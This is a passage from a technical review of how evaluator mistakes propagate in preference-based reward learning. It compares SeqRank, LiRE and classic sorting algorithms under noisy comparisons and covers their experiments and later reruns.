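if enough clips follow. Unlike in a bisected list, a mistake late in the session generally does more harm than an early one, until there are too few clips left for the damage to play out.

In a session of 50 answers, which produces about 168 labels, one wrong answer at a random point makes 23 labels false on average, by exact count. Promoted weak clips account for more than 99% of these false labels. An evaluator who gets 2% of the answers wrong therefore produces about 14% false labels. The share would be about 2% with independent pairs or a balanced search tree, and about 4% with a search tree grown in random order. With sequential comparison instead of root comparison, the share is just under 3%, because the runs are short and a wrong answer makes only about two labels false.

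These figures assume a constant error rate, which may make root comparison look worse than it is, because most of its questions compare an average clip with the best one so far. If people make mistakes only on close calls, they will rarely promote a clip much worse than the old root, so few clips will lie between the two. The danger comes from lapses of attention on easy questions, which can make a much worse clip the root.

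Repeating the question whenever a new clip beats the root would guard against such lapses. In a session of 50 correct answers, this would add only three or four questions, yet it would recheck every answer that could put a weak clip at the root. It wouldn't help if the evaluator made the same mistake twice.

### Experiments with a simulated evaluator who is always right

Hwang and colleagues tested SeqRank in simulation on five locomotion tasks, such as making a four-legged robot walk, and six manipulation tasks, such as opening a drawer. They added it to two existing reward-learning systems, MRN and PEBBLE. The main results use MRN, with ten random seeds per task and the same number of answers for each method.

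| Test | Ordinary pairs | Sequential | Root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, average reward | 409 | 452 | 528 |
| Manipulation, average success | 65.7% | 66.5% | 82.1% |
| Real robot arm, success | 34.4% | 41.0% | 50.5% |
| User satisfaction, 1 to 5 | 2.20 | 3.00 | 3.93 |

Root comparison beat ordinary pairs by 29.0% in locomotion and 25.0% in manipulation, and it did better on all 11 tasks. Nearly two thirds of the locomotion gain came from the four-legged walker, whose reward rose from 354 to 729. The gains for the two-legged walker and the running cheetah were 5% and 7%, which are small compared with the variation between seeds. Sequential comparison gained 10.3% in locomotion and only 1.2% in manipulation.

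In the real-robot test, an arm had to place a block on a target. Hwang and colleagues trained it for 20,000 steps in simulation and 3,000 in the real world, using 800 answers. The reward model's accuracy was 75.8% with ordinary pairs, 80.9% with sequential comparison and 84.9% with root comparison.

The simulated evaluator adds up the true reward of each clip and always prefers the clip with the higher total, so every simulated answer and every inferred preference is correct. These experiments show that extra correct labels help, but they can't show what happens when a wrong answer puts a weak clip at the root. The main paper reports no test with deliberately wrong answers.

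The study with people comes closer. Its 35 participants trained the simulated cheetah to run. Five trained it from scratch with 200 answers, and the other 30 gave 20 answers each to fine-tune models that had already learned from simulated answers. In the training from scratch, root comparison earned 47.7% more reward than ordinary pairs, and sequential comparison earned 38.6% more. Participants also said that comparing each new clip with their favourite was convenient. Human mistakes evidently didn't eliminate the gain on this task, but five people is a small sample, and they mostly judged how far the cheetah had moved, which is fairly easy to see.

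In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) give reasons to expect trouble on harder tasks. They tested PEBBLE and MRN without SeqRank and flipped a fixed share of the simulated answers. When 10% of the answers were wrong, PEBBLE succeeded at pressing a button 93% of the time. When 30% were wrong, it succeeded 22% of the time, even with twice as many answers. MRN makes better use of correct answers, but wrong ones lower its success rate more. On a hammering task with correct answers, MRN succeeded 67% of the time and PEBBLE 37%. Averaged over five error rates, MRN's success rate fell to 6% and PEBBLE's to 26%. Cheng and colleagues conclude that trying to learn from less feedback makes systems rely too much on its quality.

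They also had five students with no background in robotics judge simulated backflips. The students disagreed with an expert-written reward function nearly 40% of the time. With answers like these, SeqRank's root comparison would probably pass an even larger share of false labels to the reward model.

### Dependent labels and wrong labels

Hwang and colleagues do analyse one risk of inferring labels, which is that the labels are no longer independent. An inferred label contains nothing that the evaluator's answers didn't already imply. Standard theory about how well a model will do on new data assumes independent examples, so it doesn't apply directly. Their replacement has the form

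loss on new pairs ≤ loss on training pairs + C × √((Δ + 1)/S)

and holds with a chosen level of confidence. S is the total number of labels, and Δ is the largest number of other labels that any one label depends on. C depends on the confidence level and on the number of clips in a session, among other things.

The factor Δ + 1 comes from a general method in Zhang and Amini's *Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence* (2022). The method represents each label as a dot, joins two dots if their labels depend on each other, and colours the dots so that no joined pair shares a colour. This never takes more than Δ + 1 colours. The labels of any one colour are independent, so the standard theory works for each colour separately, and combining the results introduces a factor of Δ + 1. In effect, S dependent labels count as S/(Δ + 1) independent ones.

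The reduction is large for root comparison. With 51 clips and 95% confidence, the paper's limit on Δ is about 96, so the 93 labels from an average session count as slightly less than one independent label. The limit for sequential comparison is about 9, so its 70 or so labels count as seven, while the labels from 50 ordinary pairs count as 50.

Hwang and colleagues nevertheless prove that the bounds for root comparison and ordinary pairs shrink at the same rate, √(ln(T)/T), where T is the number of sessions. The two statements are compatible because the rate describes how the bounds shrink as sessions accumulate, not how much each session contributes. They argue that fitting the training labels quickly matters more in practice than these worst-case bounds, and their simulations support this claim, at least when all the labels are true.

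Wrong labels are a separate problem from dependent ones. True but dependent labels can be unrepresentative because many of them involve the same few clips, but collecting more sessions evens this out. Zhang and Amini's proof relies on this averaging and requires every example to come from the same distribution as the data on which the model will be judged. The training loss is then right on average, even if it fluctuates more than it would with independent examples.

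False labels break that condition, since the aim is to predict the evaluator's true preferences. In the example with clip 1 at the root, a reward model that ranked all six clips perfectly would disagree with six of the 14 labels, and training would push it away from the correct ranking. More sessions shrink the square-root term, but the share of false labels doesn't fall if the evaluator keeps making mistakes at the same rate.

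## LiRE: binary insertion used to build training data

SeqRank asks one question about each new clip and leaves most pairs without a label. Choi and colleagues designed LiRE (Listwise Reward Estimation) to find a full order instead. LiRE places each clip in a ranked list by binary insertion, using about two answers per clip, and trains the reward model on every pair in the list, which gives eleven labels for each answer. Choi and colleagues report that LiRE is robust to wrong answers. This is surprising when each answer produces so many labels, but less so given the arithmetic of binary insertion. The experiment covers only two tasks and one kind of mistake.

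### How the lists work

LiRE is meant for offline learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try new actions. The evaluator can call a clip better than, worse than or equal to another, so the ranked list is made up of groups of clips that count as equally good. Binary insertion works as before, with a clip from the middle group as the pivot. If the evaluator calls the two clips equal, the new clip joins that group. If the search ends without a tie, the clip starts a new group.

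After 100 answers, LiRE closes the list and starts another with new clips, so 500 answers give five lists. Choi and colleagues capped the lists because a longer list takes more questions per clip, and they wanted the budget to cover more clips. The reward model trains on every pair within a list, with a label of ½ for two clips in the same group. Pairs of clips from different lists get no label.

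LiRE also changes the formula that turns scores into predictions. The usual Bradley–Terry formula uses the exponential of each score, but LiRE uses the score itself, which must then be positive:

P(A beats B) = r(A) / (r(A) + r(B))

Suppose the evaluator prefers clip C to clip B 88% of the time, and B to clip A just as often. The exponential formula fits this with evenly spaced scores, such as 0, 2 and 4. The linear formula needs each score to be 7.4 times the one below, such as 1, 7.4 and 54.6. An agent trained on the second set gains far more reward by behaving like C. Choi and colleagues wanted these wider gaps at the top of the scale because they separate the best clips from the good ones. The gaps would presumably also magnify any mistake that puts a poor clip at the top.

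### One list of a hundred answers

In Choi and colleagues' simulations, each answer placed an average of 0.474 clips in the list and produced an average of 11.33 labels. A list built from 100 answers therefore holds about 47 clips, in about nine groups, and yields about 1,100 labels.

Much of this efficiency comes from ties, which end the search early and leave more questions for other clips. If the evaluator never called two clips equal, 100 answers would place only about 28 clips and give 378 labels. LiRE produces more labels when the evaluator is less able to tell clips apart. Someone who called every pair equal would place 101 clips with 100 answers and generate 5,050 labels, but they would all be uninformative ties.

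If the evaluator makes one mistake, at the first pivot in a clip's search, the clip lands on average about 12 ranks from its true place, or a quarter of the list. About 12 labels become false, roughly 1% of the labels in the list. One wrong judgment in 100 independent pairs would also make 1% of those labels false.

| | 100 independent pairs | One LiRE list |
|---|---|---|
| Clips | 200 | about 47 |
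| Labels | 100 | about 1,100 |
| False labels after one mistake at a first pivot | 1 | about 12 |
| Share of false labels | 1% | about 1% |

In the worst case the clip ends up on the wrong side of all 46 others, which spoils about 4% of the list.

The cap limits how many labels one mistake can make false, but it hardly changes the share of false labels. Suppose 500 answers were used to build a single list of 200 clips. A mistake at the first pivot would move a clip about 50 ranks instead of 12, but the list would also produce about 20,000 labels, compared with 5,700 from five short lists. About 0.2% of the labels would be false in both cases.

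Short lists help more in two other ways. A misplaced clip can become a pivot and send later clips the wrong way, but only until the list closes. Separate lists can also contradict each other, which the labels within one list never do. If a similar clip is placed correctly in another list, the reward model has to fit both sets of labels.

Ties can produce false labels even when the evaluator makes no mistake. Choi and colleagues' simulated evaluator calls two clips equal if their total rewards differ by less than 12.5, on a scale from 0 to 250. It would judge a clip worth 110 equal to clips worth 100 and 120, but would prefer 120 to 100. If LiRE compares the 100 and 120 clips with the 110 clip, it puts all three in the same group and falsely labels 100 and 120 as a tie. This happens because LiRE treats ties as transitive, which they aren't for an evaluator with a threshold like this. The errors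 are small, though, since the clips are close in quality.

### What the lists contribute

On a popular benchmark, offline agents can do well even with a completely wrong reward, so Choi and colleagues first collected new recordings of a simulated robot arm doing eight tasks and checked that wrong rewards led to failure. On the task of closing a box, for example, an agent trained on the true reward succeeded 93% of the time, and one whose reward was always zero succeeded less than 1% of the time.

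They then tested lists and the linear score separately, with 500 correct answers. Averaged over the eight tasks, the success rates were:

| | Exponential score | Linear score |
|---|---|---|
| Independent pairs | 40.4% | 53.7% |
| LiRE's lists | 45.9% | 74.8% |

Agents trained on the true reward averaged 86%. Lists added 21 percentage points with the linear score but only 5 with the exponential score. Nearly all of the 21-point gain came from four tasks. The largest gain was on pressing a button behind a wall, where success rose from 8% to 79%. On the other four tasks, lists changed success by about two points or less.

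The linear score matters less if the reward model trains for longer. When Choi and colleagues raised the number of passes through the data from 300 to 5,000, success with the exponential score averaged 57% for independent pairs and 75% for lists. So the extra labels help even without the linear score, at least when they are correct.

LiRE also beat SeqRank when both used the linear score, by 74.8% to 61.8% with 500 answers and by 82.9% to 67.5% with 1,000. More than half of the lead at 500 answers came from the task with the button behind the wall. At 1,000 answers, SeqRank was ahead on three of the eight tasks. Choi and colleagues quote the theoretical feedback efficiency of sequential comparison, so they probably tested that version of SeqRank. The root comparison version did better in Hwang and colleagues' experiments and might have narrowed the gap.

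To see how list length matters, Choi and colleagues kept the total at 500 answers and varied the number per list on two tasks.

| Answers per list | Pressing a button from above | Pulling a lever |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent pairs) | 36.9% | 70.2% |
| 2 | 59.5% | 69.8% |
| 10 | 53.6% | 70.5% |
| 20 | 65.1% | 92.7% |
| 50 | 71.3% | 93.4% |
| 100 | 67.2% | 95.7% |
| 500 | 77.7% | 99.3% |

A single list of 500 did best on both tasks, although the default cap is 100. Results on the button task varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 18 points at 500 and 19 at 100, so the smaller differences there mean little. All the answers in this test were correct, which favours long lists if mistakes do more harm in long lists than in short ones.

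### The noise experiment

Choi and colleagues base their claim of robustness mainly on an experiment with the same two tasks. They reversed each strict answer with probability p and, with the same probability, turned each tie into a strict preference in a random direction. They raised p from 0 to 0.3 in steps of 0.05 and compared LiRE with independent pairs, using the linear score for both.

With no errors, LiRE succeeded 67% of the time on the button task and 96% on the lever task, compared with 37% and 70% for independent pairs. Choi and colleagues show results for the other error rates only in a graph, but they report that LiRE's success fell less steeply as errors increased. On the lever task, LiRE did better with 30% of the answers wrong than independent pairs did with none wrong.

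This shows that LiRE can keep its lead when many answers are wrong. It doesn't show that LiRE's rankings contain fewer mistakes than the answers did, and LiRE could keep its lead even if they don't. If about a fraction p of the labels is false with either method, then at p = 0.3 LiRE still trains on roughly 4,000 true labels, compared with 350 from independent pairs. LiRE's labels overlap much more, since they come from about 240 clips instead of 1,000, but the experiments without errors had already shown that having more labels outweighs the overlap on these tasks.

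The lever task also leaves little room for improvement. Agents trained on the true reward succeed 98% of the time, and LiRE starts at 96%. A reward model may be able to lose a lot of accuracy before the arm stops pulling the lever, so the ranking could get much worse while the success rate falls only slightly.

Choi and colleagues use the same symbol for the evaluator's answers and for the labels extracted from a list, so it is unclear which of the two they reversed in the experiment. If they reversed labels after building the lists, no mistake could have spread, and the experiment would not measure the effect of mistakes on sorting. They describe the noise as affecting "preference feedback", a term they otherwise use for the evaluator's answers, so they probably reversed answers before the sort used them.

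If so, ties may have helped limit the effect of mistakes on LiRE. A clip that joins a group early needs fewer comparisons, so there are fewer chances for a mistake. When the experiment turned a tie into a strict preference, the clip usually moved only to a neighbouring position, among clips of nearly the same quality. The reward model may also have reduced the effect of some errors, because it scores a clip by its content and has to give similar clips similar scores.

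Counting the inverted pairs in the noisy lists would help separate these explanations. This would have been easy because the simulation contains the true rewards, but Choi and colleagues report only the agents' success. They did measure the correlation between the reward model's scores and the true rewards on the box task, again with the linear score, but in a test where all the answers were correct. The correlation was 0.74 for independent pairs and 0.96 for LiRE. Repeating the measurement at p = 0.3 would show how much the reward model corrects the errors in the lists.

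They didn't vary list length and error rate together either. By the arithmetic above, independent errors at a fixed rate should spoil about the same share of a long list as of a short one. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) gives some reason to test this. It trains language models on rankings made by a reward model, and ranking four candidates at a time did not consistently work better than comparing two. The paper attributes this to noise in the finer distinctions that longer lists require. Lists of four became more reliable when the training method allowed for errors in the ranking. That system does not use human answers to sort items, so the result applies only loosely to LiRE.

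### Mistakes that random flips leave out

Whaley's finding that people's mistakes cluster on small differences seems to hold for robot clips too. In *CLARIFY*, Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed labelers pairs of robot clips whose true rewards differed by a small, medium or large amount. The labelers, who were authors of the paper, agreed with the true reward more often as the difference grew. In this respect, Choi and colleagues' experiment was probably harder on LiRE than a real evaluator would be, because random flips hit easy comparisons, where mistakes do the most harm, as often as close ones.

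In another respect it was easier, because the simulated noise never turned a strict preference into a tie. "Equal" is a tempting answer for someone who is unsure or in a hurry. A false tie ends the search at once, so no later question can limit the error. It also puts the clip into a group whose members serve as pivots. If LiRE then picks this clip as the pivot, it compares new clips with one that may be much better or worse than the rest of the group. Always using the first clip in each group as the pivot would avoid this.

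In LiRE, the evaluator never compares the same pair of clips twice, so whether a random error would recur doesn't affect the ranking. But the ranking depends heavily on whether the evaluator keeps misjudging a particular clip. Suppose a robot arm knocks a box lid so that it looks closed from the camera's angle. The evaluator may prefer that clip to every pivot, which would put it at the top of the list. With random errors, a wrong answer is usually followed by correct ones that keep the clip close to the misjudged pivot.

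If the clip is truly the worst of 47, all 46 of its labels are false. Among independent pairs, it would probably appear only once and produce one false label. The share of false labels is again equal on average for the two methods, because a deceptive clip appears in about the same fraction of labels in each. But LiRE samples far fewer clips, so its results depend more on whether it draws a deceptive one. When it does, the reward model trains on labels that consistently rank the deceptive behaviour as the best available.

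Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested errors that depend on what is in the clips. In some settings a leading method for resisting noise did much worse than usual, and in most settings a method with no protection beat it. They did not study sorting, but their result suggests that success against random flips is a poor guide to how a system will cope with evaluators who are systematically fooled.

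### The human test and later reruns

In a test with human answers, one of LiRE's authors judged clips of the arm pressing a button from above. The author gave 200 answers for each of the three methods, and the 200 for LiRE made two lists.

| Score | Independent pairs | SeqRank | LiRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 38.0% | 40.9% | 78.3% |
| Linear | 43.3% | 74.1% | 90.7% |

LiRE's lead is large, but the test involved one expert and one task on which success is easy to see. Choi and colleagues don't report how many of the expert's answers were wrong. If few were, the test mostly confirms the results of the simulations in which the evaluator made no errors.

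Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, reran LiRE on the human answers that Choi and colleagues had released. LiRE succeeded 70.0% of the time, about 20 points below the original result with the linear score and close to the 71.2% that Yang and colleagues' own method achieved.

They also tried LiRE on human answers about a robot hand turning a pen, and it failed. It scored 4.5 and 14.4 on two sets of recordings, while an existing method scored 76.3 and 75.1. Yang and colleagues blame LiRE's reliance on repeated clips. LiRE is hard to apply to existing comparisons because unrelated pairs don't form a list. The pen results are weak evidence of how LiRE handles ordinary mistakes, since 60% of the human answers in one set and 55% in the other contradicted the true reward.

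LiRE's results depended heavily on the robot in simulations with 2,000 answers and low-quality recordings. Of the five existing methods Yang and colleagues tested, it was the best for a running cheetah and the worst for a two-legged walker. On a four-legged robot it averaged 379 points, compared with 631 for a method that chooses pairs on which several reward models disagree.

Mu and colleagues reran LiRE with a simulated evaluator who refuses to judge close pairs. They left these pairs out of the training data, whereas LiRE normally records them as ties. With 1,000 answers, LiRE succeeded 46% of the time at turning a dial and 63% at opening a drawer, compared with 77% and nearly 100% in the original tests. The recordings for both tasks were of the same quality as in those tests, but the clips were twice as long, and the range of differences that counted as too close to judge was about five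 times as wide relative to clip length and average reward.

We can't tell from the rerun which change made LiRE perform worse, though Choi and colleagues had already found that LiRE needs an evaluator who can make fine distinctions. When they doubled the threshold for a tie on the button task, LiRE did only about as well as independent pairs. Neither rerun reports how LiRE's success changes as the error rate rises, so the original experiment on two tasks remains the main evidence for its robustness to errors.

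Other researchers have used the recordings without the sorting method. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains on LiRE's data sets but draws its pairs at random, and does not include LiRE in its comparisons.

### Transitivity and waiting for the last answer

One of the two limitations Choi and colleagues name is that LiRE assumes transitivity, as any method that gives each clip a single score must. They suggest asking about several qualities separately and building a list for each. For example, an evaluator might rank clips once for speed and once for smoothness, without having to weigh one against the other.

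LiRE's other limitation is that it needs each answer before it can choose the next question, whereas independent pairs can go to hundreds of people at once. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show that a designer can select informative comparisons in batches that people answer in parallel.

Choi and colleagues reply that LiRE needs fewer answers. With 200 answers, it averaged 66% success over the eight tasks, compared with 44% for independent pairs with 1,000 answers. But this comparison used the linear score for LiRE and the exponential score for independent pairs. With the linear score, independent pairs reached 54% from 500 answers.

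The cap on list length recovers some of the lost time, because the lists are independent and different people can build them simultaneously. At three to five seconds per answer, one person would need 25 to 42 minutes for 500 answers, while five people could build the five lists in 5 to 8 minutes. They wouldn't need to agree on what counts as a good clip, since LiRE never compares clips across lists.

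## Quicksort, merge sort and bubble sort with unreliable answers

Quicksort and merge sort also produce a full ranking, and they need about as many comparisons as binary insertion, which LiRE uses. Bubble sort needs far more, but it compares the same items repeatedly, so a later answer can undo an earlier mistake. Whether it is a good choice depends on how else a designer could use the extra questions.

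### One mistake in three algorithms

Suppose eight items, numbered from 1 (worst) to 8 (best), start in the order 7, 8, 2, 1, 4, 6, 3, 5, and each algorithm sorts them from worst to best. The evaluator wrongly prefers item 1 to item 7 the first time the two are compared and answers all other questions correctly.

Quicksort picks a pivot, here the first item, and compares every other item with it. This splits the other items into a worse group and a better group, and quicksort then sorts each group in the same way. The first pivot is 7, and the mistake puts 1 in the better group with 8. Quicksort never compares items from different groups, so 1 stays in the better group.

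Merge sort first sorts pairs of items and then merges short sorted lists into longer ones. To merge two lists, it compares the worst remaining item of each and moves the loser to the output. In the second round, it merges the list 7, 8 with the list 1, 2. The evaluator mistakenly judges 7 to be worse than 1, so 7 goes first and the result is 7, 1, 2, 8. The last round merges this list with 3, 4, 5, 6. Item 7 correctly beats all four of these items, so they go into the output first, while 1 and 2 stay behind 7. Item 2 ends up five ranks too high, although the evaluator never misjudged it.

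Bubble sort goes through the list from one end to the other, compares each item with the next one, and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Then it starts again. The evaluator first compares items 7 and 1 in the second pass, and the wrong answer leaves them unswapped. They are still neighbours in the third pass, so the evaluator compares them again, gets it right, and 7 moves towards its place.

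| | Quicksort | Merge sort | Bubble sort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final ranking | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 1, 8 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 1, 2, 8 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| Comparisons | 16 | 14 | 56 |
| Inverted pairs (of 28) | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Total displacement | 12 | 20 | 0 |

The 56 comparisons are for the simplest version of bubble sort, which makes eight full passes. A common shortcut makes each pass one comparison shorter than the last, on the assumption that the best items have already reached the end. That halves the number of comparisons, but here it would leave 6 and 7 in the wrong order, because the sort would stop checking 7's place before 7 got there.

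Bubble sort also depends on the evaluator answering differently the second time. If the evaluator always preferred 1 to 7, item 7 could never get past 1, and the list would settle at 2, 7, 1, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8. That ranking has six inverted pairs, as many as quicksort's.

### What a mistake costs in quicksort and merge sort

Quicksort makes the same comparisons as a search tree grown in random order, so at a small error rate p, a fraction of about 2p of its pairs end up inverted on average. Single runs can be far from this average. For 1,000 items and an error rate of one in 1,000, the average is about 1,000 inverted pairs, and the variance that Alonso and colleagues derived gives a standard deviation of roughly 650. At this rate the evaluator makes about one mistake in the first round of comparisons, and the number of inverted pairs depends heavily on how far from the pivot the misjudged item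 belongs. Alonso and colleagues conjecture that when mistakes are rarer still, the earliest one causes most of the inversions.

As a mildly helpful side effect, higher error rates reduce the number of rounds quicksort needs. If the pivot is a poor item, most of the others belong in the better group, so most mistakes move items into the smaller group and make the split more even.

Hadjicostas and Lakshmanan (2011), in *Recursive merge sort with erroneous comparisons*, analysed merge sort using several measures of disorder, including inverted pairs and runs (stretches of the list that are already in order). Their *Measures of disorder and straight insertion sort with erroneous comparisons* (2011) covers insertion sort. The same mistake can look large when measured by inverted pairs and small when measured by runs. Merge sort's ranking in the example has ten inverted pairs but only two runs,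 3 to 7 and then 1, 2, 8. The break falls between 7 and 1, the pair that the evaluator misjudged. After a single mistake in merge sort or quicksort, the break always falls between the two misjudged items. One extra pass over all the neighbours, which takes n − 1 questions, would therefore compare that pair again.

The average cost of a mistake in merge sort follows from the way it holds items back. Suppose the n items start in random order, n is a power of two, and the error rate p is small. Over one merge of two lists of m items each, the expected number of inverted pairs that mistakes cause is

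p × [ 2m²(2m+1) / ((m+1)(m+2)) + 4m²(n−2m) / ((m+2)(m+3)) ]

The first term counts the pairs that the merge itself inverts. The second counts the pairs that later merges invert because an item placed too early holds back the items behind it. The table gives the results for 1,024 items.

| Length of the lists merged | Comparisons | Inverted pairs per mistake | Share of all inverted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
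| 1 | 512 | 342 | 18.7% |
| 2 | 683 | 307 | 22.4% |
| 4 | 819 | 243 | 21.3% |
| 8 | 910 | 167 | 16.2% |
| 16 | 964 | 100 | 10.3% |
| 32 to 512 | 5,059 | 21 | 11.2% |

Merge sort inverts about 1.79p of the pairs, slightly fewer than quicksort, and needs about a fifth fewer comparisons. A mistake in the first round, when merge sort compares two random items, inverts 342 pairs on average. A mistake in the last merge inverts only two, because the items at the front of the two lists are nearly always close in rank.

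Merge sort suits evaluators who mostly make mistakes when comparing items of similar quality, because most of their mistakes will come in the late merges, where each does little harm.

### Ackley's deck of cards

In *Beyond efficiency*, an essay in *Communications of the ACM*, Ackley (2013) used sorting to argue that computer scientists have sacrificed robustness for efficiency. Efficient programs leave out the redundant work they would need to recover from faults.

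The demonstration sorted shuffled decks of 52 cards with quicksort, merge sort and bubble sort. In 10% of comparisons the program gave a random answer, which was sometimes correct by chance. Ackley added up how far each card ended up from its correct position and averaged the totals over 1,000 decks. The worst possible score is 1,352, and a random order scores 901 on average. Bubble sort did much better than the other two. Ackley credited its repeated comparisons, which correct many errors, and its short moves, which limit the damage from the rest.

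Quicksort and merge sort became competitive with bubble sort when Ackley repeated each comparison six times and used the most common answer. Ackley considered this a crude fix that suits only independent faults. In a second test, the comparison program also got stuck half the time and repeated its previous answer. Bubble sort's error rose to nearly 90, while quicksort's exceeded 550 and merge sort's exceeded 650. Even with six repeats, the errors of quicksort and merge sort stayed above 250.

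The essay doesn't compare the number of questions, which matters most when a person has to answer them. Ackley's bubble sort made 52 passes of 51 comparisons, or 2,652. Textbook versions of quicksort and merge sort need about 273 and 234 comparisons for 52 items, and making each comparison six times raises those totals to about 1,640 and 1,400. So when faults were independent, repeating comparisons in quicksort and merge sort gave accuracy similar to bubble sort's with fewer comparisons.

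The test with stuck answers is better evidence for bubble sort, but this kind of fault probably favoured it. Once a list is nearly sorted, almost every pair of neighbours that bubble sort compares is already in order, so repeating the last answer is usually correct. In quicksort and merge sort, the right answer keeps changing. A tired evaluator who clicks the same button several times in a row might produce this kind of fault, but one who misunderstands what a clip shows would not.

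Entropic Thoughts' blog post *Bubble Sort Is Not Robust Either* offers a different explanation. Bubble sort usually stops only after a full pass without a swap, so it checks the whole list before it finishes. In a test with 10% of answers wrong, plain insertion sort had an average error of 800, bubble sort 1.84, and insertion sort with the same check 0.16. But according to the post's appendix, Ackley's program had no such check and always made 52 passes, so the check can't explain Ackley's result.

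The check also takes a very large number of comparisons when answers are unreliable. A pass without a swap requires 51 answers in a row that the cards are in order, and each answer has at most a 90% chance of saying so. The chance of finishing on any given pass is therefore below 0.5%, and bubble sort needs at least 11,000 comparisons on average to sort 52 cards. The post calls checked insertion sort much more efficient, but the published code needs at least ten times as many comparisons. Each pass begins by comparing the first card with the last, and a bug makes the program treat the correct answer as a sign that the deck is out of order. When the deck is sorted, the program can stop only if the evaluator gets that comparison wrong.

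Elmenreich, Ibounig and Fehérvári (2009) had already run a fairer test in *Robustness versus Performance in Sorting and Tournament Algorithms*, comparing algorithms on both accuracy and number of comparisons. They sorted random numbers between 0 and 100 and added random noise to both numbers before each comparison, so only numbers close in value could be put in the wrong order. Bubble sort was again more accurate than merge sort or quicksort. But a round robin, which compares every pair once and ranks items by their number of wins, was more accurate than bubble sort and needed fewer comparisons.

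With 50 items and noise of up to 10 points either way, merge sort beat quicksort, heap sort, selection sort and insertion sort on both measures, though its lead over quicksort was small. Insertion sort, here the ordinary kind that moves each new item along the list one step at a time, was slow and inaccurate. A wrong answer at any step can stop the item too early, and later items may then stop at the misplaced one.

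These results rule out bubble sort for human feedback. Ackley's version would need 999,000 comparisons for 1,000 items, which would take one person between 830 and 1,390 hours at three to five seconds each. With that many comparisons, the evaluator could compare every pair twice, giving the designer a direct answer for every label.

### When most mistakes fall on close pairs

Ackley's faults affect easy comparisons as often as hard ones. Maystre and Grossglauser instead assumed that answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, and found that a single run of quicksort then does about as well as possible. They also showed that quicksort always finishes and never compares the same pair twice, however many answers are wrong.

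To say more, they had to assume something about the scores, since a set of nearly identical items is hard to rank with any method. In their model, the gap between neighbouring items varies at random around an average of 1/λ, and the average is the same throughout the ranking. A large λ means that the items are close together and the answers are noisy. Two items k ranks apart then have an average gap of k/λ, and the evaluator misjudges them with probability at most

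(λ / (λ + 1))^k

This falls quickly as k grows. By the bound described earlier, the total displacement is at most twice the sum of the rank gaps between misjudged pairs. If quicksort compared every pair, which is the worst case, the expected total would be at most

2n × Σ k (λ / (λ + 1))^k = 2nλ(λ + 1)

Dividing by n gives an average displacement of at most 2λ(λ + 1) ranks per item, however long the list is. No method that compares each pair at most once can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Such a method has only one answer about each pair of neighbours, and a fixed share of those answers will be wrong.

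The bound's constants are loose. With λ = 5, the bound allows an average displacement of 60 ranks. In the paper's simulations, displacement seemed to grow in proportion to λ, not λ².

The assumption about gaps is also demanding, because λ stays fixed only if the range of scores grows with the list. With λ = 5, a list of 100 items covers about 20 points on the Bradley–Terry scale and a list of 1,000 covers about 200. But a designer who records more clips of the same robot usually gets more clips within the same range of quality. If that range is 10 points, λ is about 10 for 100 clips and about 100 for 1,000, and the bound is no longer useful. Ailon's theorem, that quicksort orders two items as reliably as a direct comparison would, still applies. The share of inverted pairs then stays about the same as the list grows, so the number of ranks by which each clip is off grows roughly in proportion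 to the length of the list.

### Sorting again and fitting a model

A second quicksort of the same items uses different random pivots and gets fresh answers, so it makes different mistakes. Maystre and Grossglauser combine many runs in a procedure they call Multisort. For each pair of items, they find which one ranks higher in most of the runs, then order the items by how many others they beat. They prove that with enough runs, all but a vanishing share of items end up at exactly the right rank.

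The number of runs has to grow in proportion to λ² log⁵ n, which is far smaller than n for very long lists. The method is still impractical, because with the constant from the proof, 1,000 items at λ = 5 would need about 280 million runs.

Their practical method is simpler:

1. Fix a budget of comparisons.
2. Sort the items repeatedly until the budget runs out, cutting the last sort short if necessary.
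3. Throw away the rankings and keep every answer.
4. Fit a Bradley–Terry model to all the answers and rank the items by their fitted scores.

In a simulation with 200 items, fitting a model to the answers collected by sorting gave more accurate rankings than Multisort's vote, although the guarantee covers only the vote. Sorting is used here only to choose the questions. It leads to more questions about close pairs, which are the most informative, and when the model is fitted, the other answers about the same items can offset a wrong one.

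Maystre and Grossglauser compared the method, using both quicksort and merge sort, with four other ways of choosing pairs. One picked pairs at random, and another, uncertainty sampling, always picked the pair with the closest estimated scores. The other two were Bayesian methods, which estimated how informative each possible comparison would be and picked the most informative one. All the methods ended by fitting a Bradley–Terry model.

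- On 200 simulated items with λ = 5, the Bayesian methods did best and uncertainty sampling was almost as good. Sorting was slightly worse than these and much better than random pairs.
- The second test used the preferences of 5,000 people, each of whom had ranked 10 out of 100 kinds of sushi. Whenever a method asked about a pair, it got the answer of a randomly chosen person who had ranked both. After one complete sort, slightly under 1,000 comparisons, sorting was as accurate as the Bayesian methods. Uncertainty sampling got worse as the budget grew, because it kept returning to a few pairs that were almost impossible to separate.
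- The third test had 6,120 animated images, ranked by how well they expressed happiness. After a million comparisons, the total displacement from random pairs was 14% larger than with quicksort and 23% larger than with merge sort. Merge sort needed about half as many comparisons as random pairs to reach the same accuracy.

The main advantage of sorting was speed. With 1,000 items, the two Bayesian methods took 40 and 71 seconds to choose the next question, uncertainty sampling took half a second, and sorting took less than a hundred-thousandth of a second. Maystre and Grossglauser measured these times on their server in 2017, and newer hardware would shorten them. But an evaluator who answers in three to five seconds can't wait anywhere near 40 seconds for the next question, and with 10,000 items the Bayesian methods ran for more than ten hours without choosing a question.

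Merge sort did slightly better than quicksort, even though the guarantee is for quicksort. It uses fewer comparisons per run, so more runs fit within the same number of comparisons. The reduction is 21% at 1,024 items and 28% in very long lists. Maystre and Grossglauser give it as 39%, but that is how many more comparisons quicksort needs than merge sort in very long lists.

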